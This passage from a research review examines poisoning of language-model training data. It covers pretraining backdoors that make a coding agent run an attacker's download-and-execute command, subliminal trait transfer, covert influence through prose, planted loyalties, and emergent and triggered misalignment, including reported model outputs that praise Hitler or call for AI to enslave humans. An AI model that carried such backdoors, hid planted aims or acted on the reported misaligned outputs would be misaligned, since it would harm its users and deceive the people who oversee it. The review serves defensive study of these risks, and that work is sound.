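Hu and colleagues directly tested whether a planted behaviour survives later training on clean data, using the coding agent described at the start of the first section. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and put poison only in that stage. They then trained the models to act as command-line agents, using about 144,000 clean fine-tuning examples, 9,369 clean preference pairs and 200 clean reinforcement-learning tasks. The planted behaviour was to run one fixed command that downloads and executes a program from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can change that program at any time without altering the model again.

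The study compared two triggers. One is a kind of file path that a particular company's computers would contain, so it occurs naturally in the victim's own requests. The other is a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page.

With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the attack success rate in the finished 4-billion-parameter model was 92.7% for the natural trigger and 10.5% for the rare string. To calculate these rates, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. On a single attempt, the command appeared 50.9% of the time with the natural trigger and 1.8% with the rare string.

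Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one hit. This is reasonable for the natural trigger at a company whose staff use the agent all day, but the measure overstates the attack's success when the attacker gets only one chance. The hits were also unevenly spread. In the best rare-string run, the single-attempt rate was 4.0%. If every prompt had the same chance, about 73% of prompts would have produced at least one hit in 32 tries, but only 20% did. Some requests set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did, so repeating the same task helps the attacker less than one might expect from the 4.0% rate.

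Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the natural trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues think the rate started low because a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the conversation format in which the agent works. If so, post-training made the planted behaviour usable, and testing the model right after pretraining would have understated the danger.

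The poisoned models otherwise looked normal. They never produced the attacker's command on 300 ordinary command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and after post-training they were about as good as the clean one at writing commands.

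The evidence for normal behaviour is somewhat weaker for the natural trigger. Its test prompts were requests to set up software, a task in which downloading a script is unremarkable. The reported controls don't include the same requests with another company's name in the path, so there is some doubt about how specific the behaviour is to that company.

### Comparing the two doses

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. This is about 240 times the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues needed. The difference in the number of documents is even larger, because Hu and colleagues' documents were only roughly 200 tokens each.

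Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, running each only once because of the cost. The table compares three of their doses for the 4-billion-parameter model with Souly and colleagues' result. The token counts for the smaller doses, and the figure of half a million documents, follow from the rates Hu and colleagues report.

| | Souly and colleagues, 13B | Hu and colleagues, main runs | Hu and colleagues, smaller dose | Hu and colleagues, smallest dose |
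|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned documents** | 250 | about 500,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| **Poisoned tokens** | 420,000 | 100 million | about 500,000 | about 50,000 |
| **Share of training data** | 0.00016% | 0.1% | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |
| **Planted behaviour** | Gibberish | Running a command | Running a command | Running a command |
| **Clean post-training before the test** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | Worked in all runs | 92.7% (natural trigger), 10.5% (rare string) | 1.4% (rare string) | 0% (natural trigger) |

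Hu and colleagues ran five experiments with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, and none of the finished agents ever ran the command. These documents differ too much in length from the ones Souly and colleagues used to conclude that 250 documents work for gibberish but fail for agents. The 2,500-document run is a fairer comparison because it used about as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues did. In that run the backdoor barely survived, appearing at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of single attempts.

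At least two things could explain why the agent needed more poisoned data. Running an exact command in a new setting is harder to learn than producing noise, and the agent went through post-training before anyone tested it. No experiment has separated these explanations. The content of the documents also matters. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two ways, and the figures above come from the more effective one. At the same 0.1% dose, the other reached 3.2% with the natural trigger and had no measurable effect with the rare string.

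Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of comments planted on the open web would reach a training set. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents in and about 385 million to get half a million in, even if every comment could hold a whole document. A determined state might manage 190,000 attempts, but website operators could hardly miss 385 million.

### Count or share?

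For backdoors, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call. Its 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. A run counted as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. There was no steady trend in success by poisoned share.

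A plausible explanation is that when a trigger appears only in poisoned documents, training on more ordinary text does not weaken the model's response to it. The Llama experiment fits this explanation. Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, so the data that grew a hundredfold was harmless material unrelated to the planted behaviour.

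The share of poisoned data still affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. In *SilentCall*, the harmless examples taught the model not to show the hidden behaviour when the trigger was absent. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as much harmless data as poison, 31 produced models that showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. With too little harmless data, the behaviour also appeared in normal use, where somebody would probably notice it. This constrains whoever assembles a small fine-tuning dataset, but it hardly affects pretraining, where clean text far outweighs the poison.

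A constant bias might work differently, because it has no trigger and so competes with everything else in the training data on the subject. In their brand-preference experiment, Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens, and the bias before fine-tuning grew with the share. But for a single model, a larger share also means more poisoned tokens, so that comparison can't show whether the share or the number matters. Comparing models of different sizes can. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share, larger models were trained on more poisoned tokens.

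| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Approximate poisoned tokens | Shift towards the planted brand (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 |

The shift follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. When the share was 0.001%, the bias was nearly four times as strong in the larger model, which had trained on eleven times as many poisoned tokens. When the two models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, their shifts were within two points of each other despite a tenfold difference in share. The larger model also trained on more data overall, so these comparisons don't isolate the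 effect of the number of poisoned tokens. Ordinary web text may also seldom compare these particular brands. There would be far more competing text on a heavily discussed subject, such as a war or an election, so the share could well matter there.

General damage is the clearest case where researchers measure the dose by share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, planted no particular behaviour. They corrupted a fraction of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

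*Δ ≈ C × ε^a*

Here *Δ* is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues show that *a* should equal 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share and the clean model sits at its optimum, because a small move away from a minimum barely raises the loss. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the disproportionate influence of rare, extreme examples. *C* and *a* also varied with the model's size and the length of training, so the formula can't yet predict the damage to a much larger model.

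It makes sense that general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, since it is an average over everything the model can do. Together, the two findings mean that as a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents should do less general damage, because they make up a smaller share of it, but the backdoor should remain. Developers who watch for a drop in overall quality would then be less likely to notice the poisoning.

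### Are larger models easier to poison?

Attack success rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. With the natural trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The single-attempt rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. With the rare string, the 32-attempt rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three models trained on the same amount of data with the same amount of poison, so dilution can't explain the rise. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

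Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the runs varied widely. With the natural trigger, the middle model's rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the smallest model's from 0.5% to 30.6%. The largest model's rate stayed above both ranges, between 87.9% and 96.7%, so the rise for the natural trigger is probably real. For the rare string, the ranges overlap, and one of the extra runs shows how noisy the results are. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, about five times the average for models of the same size trained on roughly ten times as many poisoned documents. Its dataset was smaller, but the poisoned share was also lower, at 0.025%.

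Souly and colleagues found no such rise, as their gibberish backdoor succeeded about equally often at every model size. The results are compatible, because their larger models also trained on more clean data, which may have offset any greater ability to learn from few examples. The backdoor also worked at every size with 250 documents, which left less room for improvement.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted brand preference through fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that ordinary chat training teaches a model to give balanced answers to questions about products, which directly counteracts a brand preference, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean data included nothing about how the agent should treat one company's files. If this explanation is correct, larger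 models learn both the poison and the correction better, and the outcome depends on whether post-training contains a correction.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports attempts to plant several hidden behaviours in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and finds no steady relationship between model size and success. Backdoors that switch off refusals worked well at 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly at 4 billion and below. Backdoors that slant the sentiment of an answer worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B lost its refusals most easily, yet it resisted a misclassification backdoor that worked on nearly every other model. The models probably also differ in design and training, which may matter more than size.

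### How far the numbers carry

Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion. Neither team tested a frontier-scale training run or cites a public test of one by anyone else. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate was still rising at the largest size they tested. That is a reasonable guess from three model sizes, but commercial post-training is likely to be far longer and more varied than theirs. Many developers also now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

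Both teams' doses are also amounts that would have to survive a developer's filters.

The planted behaviours were also simple. An attacker can fully specify gibberish, a change of language or a fixed command in advance. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison could durably plant a command that adapts to the machine it runs on, or a subtle flaw tailored to each program the agent edits. A secret loyalty would need at least that much flexibility, and models seem to learn even narrow loyalties more slowly than a fixed response. There is no published figure for how much poisoned pretraining data it would take to plant a broad loyalty, and neither 250 documents nor 0.1% is a sound estimate.

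## Can ordinary-looking data change how a model behaves?

Ordinary-looking data can change a model's behaviour, although researchers have mostly shown this for simple traits, such as a favourite animal. In the poisoning experiments described so far, the planted text openly contained the behaviour it taught, so a reader might have noticed something odd. An outsider would rather plant text that looks innocent even to a careful reader. Lists of numbers can pass on a preference without visibly containing it, but mainly between copies of the same model. Prose can pass it on to a wider range of models but is probably easier to spot.

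### Learning a preference from numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, including Owain Evans, described *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data that has no visible connection with the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) breaks the basic experiment into four steps:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
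2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as the continuation of a list of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the requests and the teacher's replies.
4. They ask the student questions that bear on the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student never sees the instruction about owls, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The second and third steps are otherwise an ordinary practice that developers call distillation.

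The study appeared in Nature in 2026. According to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, a student model trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher that favoured owls named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% when the teacher had no favourite animal, which rules out the possibility that training on any list of numbers makes a model fonder of owls. The researchers found large increases for ten animals and trees. *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, adds that snippets of code and solutions to simple maths problems also carried traits.

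Harmful tendencies also passed from one model to another through numbers. EFE reports that student models trained on numbers from misaligned teacher models went on to encourage crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The trait did not pass in two more controls, one where the teacher and student came from different base models and one where the researchers showed the student the teacher's output in a prompt without training the student on it. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, a capable model might have decoded it in either case. Instead, training on the numbers seems to shift the student's weights in a way that produces the trait only if those weights resemble the teacher's. The Gemini models' tendency to deny the date, which passed to another Gemini model despite filtering, may be the same effect in commercial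 development.

### Why imitation can pass on more than it shows

Cloud and others also proved a theorem about why the shared starting point matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a few steps:

1. The teacher and student start with the same weights. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount, *Δθ_T*.
2. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. Each entry gives the change in one output when one weight changes slightly. On the inputs that the student trains on, the teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about *JΔθ_T*.
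3. The student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The step is *δθ_S = η JᵀJΔθ_T*, where *η* is a small positive number that sets its size.
4. The inner product of two movements is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Here it is *Δθ_T · δθ_S = η ‖JΔθ_T‖²*.

The right-hand side is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless *JΔθ_T* is zero, which would mean the teacher's new trait had no effect on these outputs. The argument holds regardless of what the data is about.

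A toy model with two weights shows how a student can acquire the teacher's trait by imitating its numbers. Suppose a model's fondness for owls equals its first weight, and the numbers it writes depend on the sum of both weights, which start at zero. Training the teacher to love owls raises its first weight, and therefore the sum, to 1. The student is trained only to match the numbers, so each step raises both its weights equally until they reach 0.5 and the sums match. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half its fondness for owls. In a different base model, that fondness might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the numbers, and a student could match the numbers without becoming fonder of owls.

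The theorem gives the direction of the student's first step but not how much of the trait the student ends up with. It covers the teacher's movement as a whole, so if the teacher learned several things at once, the student could move towards it overall while one of the traits weakened. The guarantee doesn't apply to transfer between different models, but the theorem doesn't rule out such transfer.

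The theorem also doesn't cover a teacher that is only instructed to love owls, because the instruction doesn't change its weights and *Δθ_T* is therefore zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Its central finding, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises it, is that the instruction works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. During fine-tuning, the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction.

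Training normally takes thousands of steps, so it matters whether the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher and student started with the same weights. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

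The student could then recognise digits with 55% accuracy on average, against about 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on any. Its updates pointed towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from the updates, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In this network, a tiny but persistent bias in the updates caused the transfer.

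Copying spare outputs on unlimited noise reveals a great deal about the teacher. Zhang and Chen also tested a setup closer to a real attack. The teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student copied only its answers about digits. In a narrow conventional network, the student made the error 41% as often as the teacher, and wider networks passed on less. Convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, passed on practically none of it. Training on a flawed model's outputs therefore doesn't always pass on the flaw.

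### How robust is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning depends on the details of training. Experiments on open models usually fine-tune with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

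They also found that the trait could mostly disappear when the prompt changed. One student, a Qwen model from Alibaba, was trained on numbers with its default system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of each conversation. When tested with the same system prompt, it named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time. With no system prompt, it did so 12.9% of the time, close to the original model's 8.9%. An attacker who doesn't control the system prompt in deployment could lose most of the effect.

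Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached a different conclusion about LoRA in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they got transfer while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested many pairs of models that differed in their starting weights, pretraining data, size or design. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much that preference typically rose in those runs.

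| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. Exceptions include a rise of 61 points between two Pythia models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability.

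Preferences passed between different models more reliably when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, with transfer in 26 of 30 pairs. However, those probabilities include the one for the animal's name, and in a related set-up transfer dropped sharply once Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from training. A web page contains only text, not these probabilities, so an outsider could exploit this route only by getting a developer to use a doctored model as a teacher.

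The transferred preference is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often become more likely to give answers related to the teacher's trait, as well as the trait itself. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) report that they could change a model's stated favourite animal without a teacher, by training it on random numbers and leaving selected numbers out. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds.

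This is fairly reassuring about data from the open web, because a developer that pretrains a new model normally starts with fresh random weights, which no outsider has. Somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model is more exposed, because an outsider can download the same weights. The risk from contractors and vendors falls somewhere in between, because their examples go into an existing model that they may not be able to copy.

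### Influence through ordinary prose

Shah, Chooi and colleagues compared number lists with prose in a 2026 preprint, *Covert Influence Between Language Models*. They told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to love one of 19 animals, then had it answer everyday requests unrelated to animals. An AI judge went through the answers three times to remove any explicit mention of the animal. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

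Prose also passed preferences between different models, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to one with 3 billion. Shah and colleagues used prose to pass sentiments about Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom from Google's Gemma to OLMo, an unrelated open model. Number lists failed between the two Qwen models, even when the researchers testing that pair chose the lists that looked most likely to work. They treat this as a null result, because numbers may be unable to pass a preference between those two models.

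Shah and colleagues have only indirect evidence about whether people would notice the preference in the data, because it comes from the model's internals, not human readers. For each animal, they identified the pattern of internal activity associated with loving it and measured how strongly each training example matched that pattern. Among prose examples, stronger matches had more influence on the student. Among number lists, the strength of the match did not predict influence, although the lists did transmit the preference. They conclude that the prose contains traces of meaning that a person could in principle recognise, but that even an insightful reader could not detect the preference in the numbers.

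A reader who knows that the answers come from a cat-loving model might notice a fondness for warm windowsills. Someone checking thousands of purchased examples without knowing what to look for probably wouldn't, and three passes by an AI judge had not removed the influence. But if Shah and colleagues are right, an outsider has to choose between number lists, which are nearly impossible to interpret but rarely work on another model, and prose, which works on more models but contains clues a reader could notice.

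A student model can also pick up a habit from text it wrote itself, if a teacher model grades each word. In one experiment, researchers instructed the teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to answer English questions in Hindi, but blocked it from recommending any Hindi characters. The student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, still used Hindi script in 44% of its test answers after training on randomly chosen prompts, and in 83% when the researchers chose the most effective prompts.

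Prose can influence a model through its prompt, without any training, although number lists failed to do so in the original study. Shah and colleagues generated 100 neutral-looking system prompts. With at least one that an AI judge considered unbiased, a model chose an option it normally avoided 58% of the time, up from 3%.

Many of these results depend on the researchers selecting the most potent examples. Shah and colleagues say that today's models don't seem able to make that selection unaided, so the results are an upper limit on what a model could do deliberately. The models' inability is less reassuring about human outsiders, who can use the same research tools. But an outsider would still need to get many chosen examples into somebody's fine-tuning data, and the student models here trained on sets of 10,000.

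### Harmless facts and missing triggers

In most experiments so far, the training data came from a model that already had the trait. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and others study harmless-looking facts that combine into an unwanted persona, and backdoors whose triggers never appear in the training data.

*Weird generalisation* means that a model draws a broad and unexpected conclusion from narrow training. In an invented example, each of several dozen documents gives an assistant one unremarkable taste or memory. If these details all fit the same notorious person, the simplest pattern for the model to learn might be to behave like that person in general. No single document would be false or offensive, so a reviewer who looked at them one at a time would have no reason to remove any.

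An *inductive backdoor* relies on the same ability to fill in a pattern. A model might learn how an assistant behaves in several situations, work out the rule that connects them, and apply it to a situation that none of the examples covered. Because the trigger isn't in the training data, an investigator couldn't find it by searching there and would have to guess what the model had inferred.

An outsider who relied on generalisation would need to predict roughly how the model's behaviour would change. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests that this may be easier than it sounds. It examines how far bad behaviour from one area of training, such as unsafe advice or excessive flattery, spreads to another (emergent misalignment is the best-known case). For each pair of areas, the relationship was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. If harmless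 facts behave similarly, an attacker could test an attack on a small open model, and a defender could run the same test to anticipate the result. This is a guess, because the study covers behaviour that is openly bad in the training examples rather than harmless facts.

### What people write about AI

Outsiders can also shape a model without meaning to. The web contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about how AI systems might deceive their makers. A model that learns to predict this text also learns what people expect an AI to do, and might act that way when told it is an AI assistant.

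Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web data. For another, they used lists of terms to find and remove most text about AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on ordinary data plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

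The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. Each scenario offered one aligned and one misaligned action, and the misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model chose the misaligned one. Some scenarios came from articles and the rest from textbooks. The researchers had based the extra documents only on the article scenarios, so that they could use the textbook scenarios to test whether the effect spread.

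| Text about AI in the training data | Misalignment score, article questions | Misalignment score, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that no document had described. The evidence that text about badly behaved AI does harm is weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% only takes the model from slightly below chance (50%) to about chance, and there was no rise on the textbook questions.

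The second row may be the most interesting for outsider influence, because it reflects text that real people wrote and published for their own reasons. Removing that text lowered the score by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, so they don't know how much the scores would vary by chance. The filter was also broad, and a model trained on almost no text about AI may respond differently to these scenarios for reasons that have little to do with how the web portrays AI.

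Some of the effect lasted through post-training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on extra text about aligned AI then scored 9% for misalignment, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Some versions that added the bad text later did cause lasting harm. An outsider who tried to corrupt a model with stories about evil AI might therefore make it less misaligned, depending on when in training the model saw them.

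The amount of text is also beyond any likely attacker. The two models given extra text each trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of it, or roughly 7.5 million documents. Hu and colleagues planted a harmful command in a coding agent with one fifty-fifth as many tokens. A person or an agency would struggle to get that much extra text past a developer's filters, but thousands of writers can produce a comparable amount over the years without coordinating or having any aim.

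### How close is this to a goal?

A secretly loyal model would have to use its own judgement to advance somebody's interests. The experiments with numbers and prose measured something much simpler, usually which animal a model names when asked. The result may not even be a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual teachers all *like* their target, such as owls, so the experiments can't show whether the student has also come to like owls or whether the concept has merely become more accessible to it. An attacker who wanted a model to favour a company would gain little if the model only mentioned the company more often.

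The sentiments that Shah and colleagues passed from Gemma to OLMo are closer to loyalty, because a model could work for a person, a church or a country. But positive sentiment toward the United Kingdom doesn't make a model work for the British government. The model also has no reason to hide that sentiment, so a few direct questions would probably reveal it.

The persona results are harder to dismiss. A capable model has already learned how to plan and deceive from its training data, so an attacker wouldn't have to teach it those skills. A persona with its own aims might use them. Tice and colleagues found that changing how a model expects an AI to act also changed its choices in scenarios that the added documents never covered. A fixed backdoor lacks that flexibility. However, their models only chose between two written options and were too small to carry out a plan. The shift was also towards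 good or bad behaviour in general and didn't favour any particular party.

A more informative experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give the student a long task in which it could help a principal nobody had mentioned, but only by disadvantaging the user and risking being caught.

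## Does planted influence show up as visible misbehaviour?

Planted influence sometimes shows up as visible misbehaviour, but developers can't count on it. Training a model on openly bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which standard tests would catch. But when the bad behaviour depends on a trigger, the side effects also mostly appear only when the trigger is present. In an experiment that planted a loyalty to one politician, auditors using fixed questions found nothing until they knew the politician's name.

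It is reasonable to hope that tampering will be obvious. An attacker who wants harmful behaviour usually has to train the model on examples of it. If those examples also made the model worse in general, users would complain, testers would investigate, and the attacker would probably lose the model before it became useful. This protects people only if the bad behaviour spreads well beyond the situations the attacker chose and appears in answers to the questions that users and testers ask.

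### Insecure code and its side effects

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others discovered by chance that bad behaviour can spread like this. They announced the finding in February 2025, and Nature published it in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler and want to harm humans*, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user.

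The researchers then asked neutral, open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers named Hitler as an inspiring figure, recommended fraud, or declared that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned model also wrote insecure code 80% of the time, as it had been trained to do, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*.

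Three comparisons narrowed down the cause:

- A model trained on secure code, in reply to the same requests, showed no misalignment. Fine-tuning on code was therefore not enough.
- A model trained on the same insecure code showed none either if the users in the examples had asked for it for educational purposes. Evans took this to mean that the apparent intention matters, and not just the code.
- A "jailbroken" model, which complies with harmful requests, behaved differently. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet it was more misaligned on several tests, including one for deception. It had not simply lost its safety training.

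If a model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, a tester would notice within a few questions. But the effect depends on the amount of training data. Models trained on only 500 distinct examples showed little misalignment, so an attacker who needs few examples may cause few side effects.

### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

The side effects are puzzling because a model could fit the training examples just by learning to write insecure code. One explanation is that it can also fit them by becoming harmful in general. That is a single change, while becoming harmful only when writing code takes the same change plus a condition. If the general change is easier to learn, training will tend to produce it first.

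Soligo and others (2026) found evidence that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability, according to a summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, to see whether any run could learn the advice equally well and still behave better elsewhere. None did so to a meaningful degree. This is encouraging for defenders, but the experiment varied only the schedule, and different training data could still produce a narrow result.

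Other researchers think the spread is less general than it looks. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before training the model on bad examples, they measured how far each prompt was from those examples in the model's internal activity. After training, the model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the examples.

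The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose and 0 would mean no relation. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and used the model layer with the strongest correlation. But the original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07), so the pattern seems to come from the training.

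Format also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples in another format, such as by turning medical advice into code with the same content, misaligned answers became 52.5% less common on average. They reject the popular explanation that the model switches to an evil persona.

This dispute matters for testing. If planted training gives the model a bad persona on every topic, almost any open-ended question might reveal it. If the harmful behaviour weakens as questions become less like the training data, testers need to ask about something close to what the attacker planted, and they usually don't know what that is.

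It is also hard to say how strong the effect is in general. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5 models, misaligned answers covered many subjects but were uncommon. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces most of an apparent recovery, in which a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, to differences in the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the scores for the same outputs.

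Visible misbehaviour is also weak evidence of tampering. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. A developer who sees a model behave slightly worse after fine-tuning has many innocent explanations to consider before suspecting an attack.

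### The same experiment with a trigger

Betley and others also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The models behaved normally unless the trigger was present, in which case they became strongly misaligned, as The Decoder reports. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the researchers adds that much of the training data for such a model could be good examples. Someone who checked a small sample might see nothing wrong.

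This is a serious problem for the hopeful argument. The bad behaviour still spread from code to other subjects, but only in conversations with the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger won't see those.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) warns, citing earlier work, that harmful triggers can degrade a model's behaviour beyond the output they control. But this side effect can be very small in finished models. The backdoored agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) misfired on at most 1.2% of ordinary queries and lost less than 1% on a standard benchmark. The example models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) kept their usual accuracy of about 88% on questions without the trigger.

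### Triggers that nobody chose

A model can also learn a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide the problem as well as reduce it.

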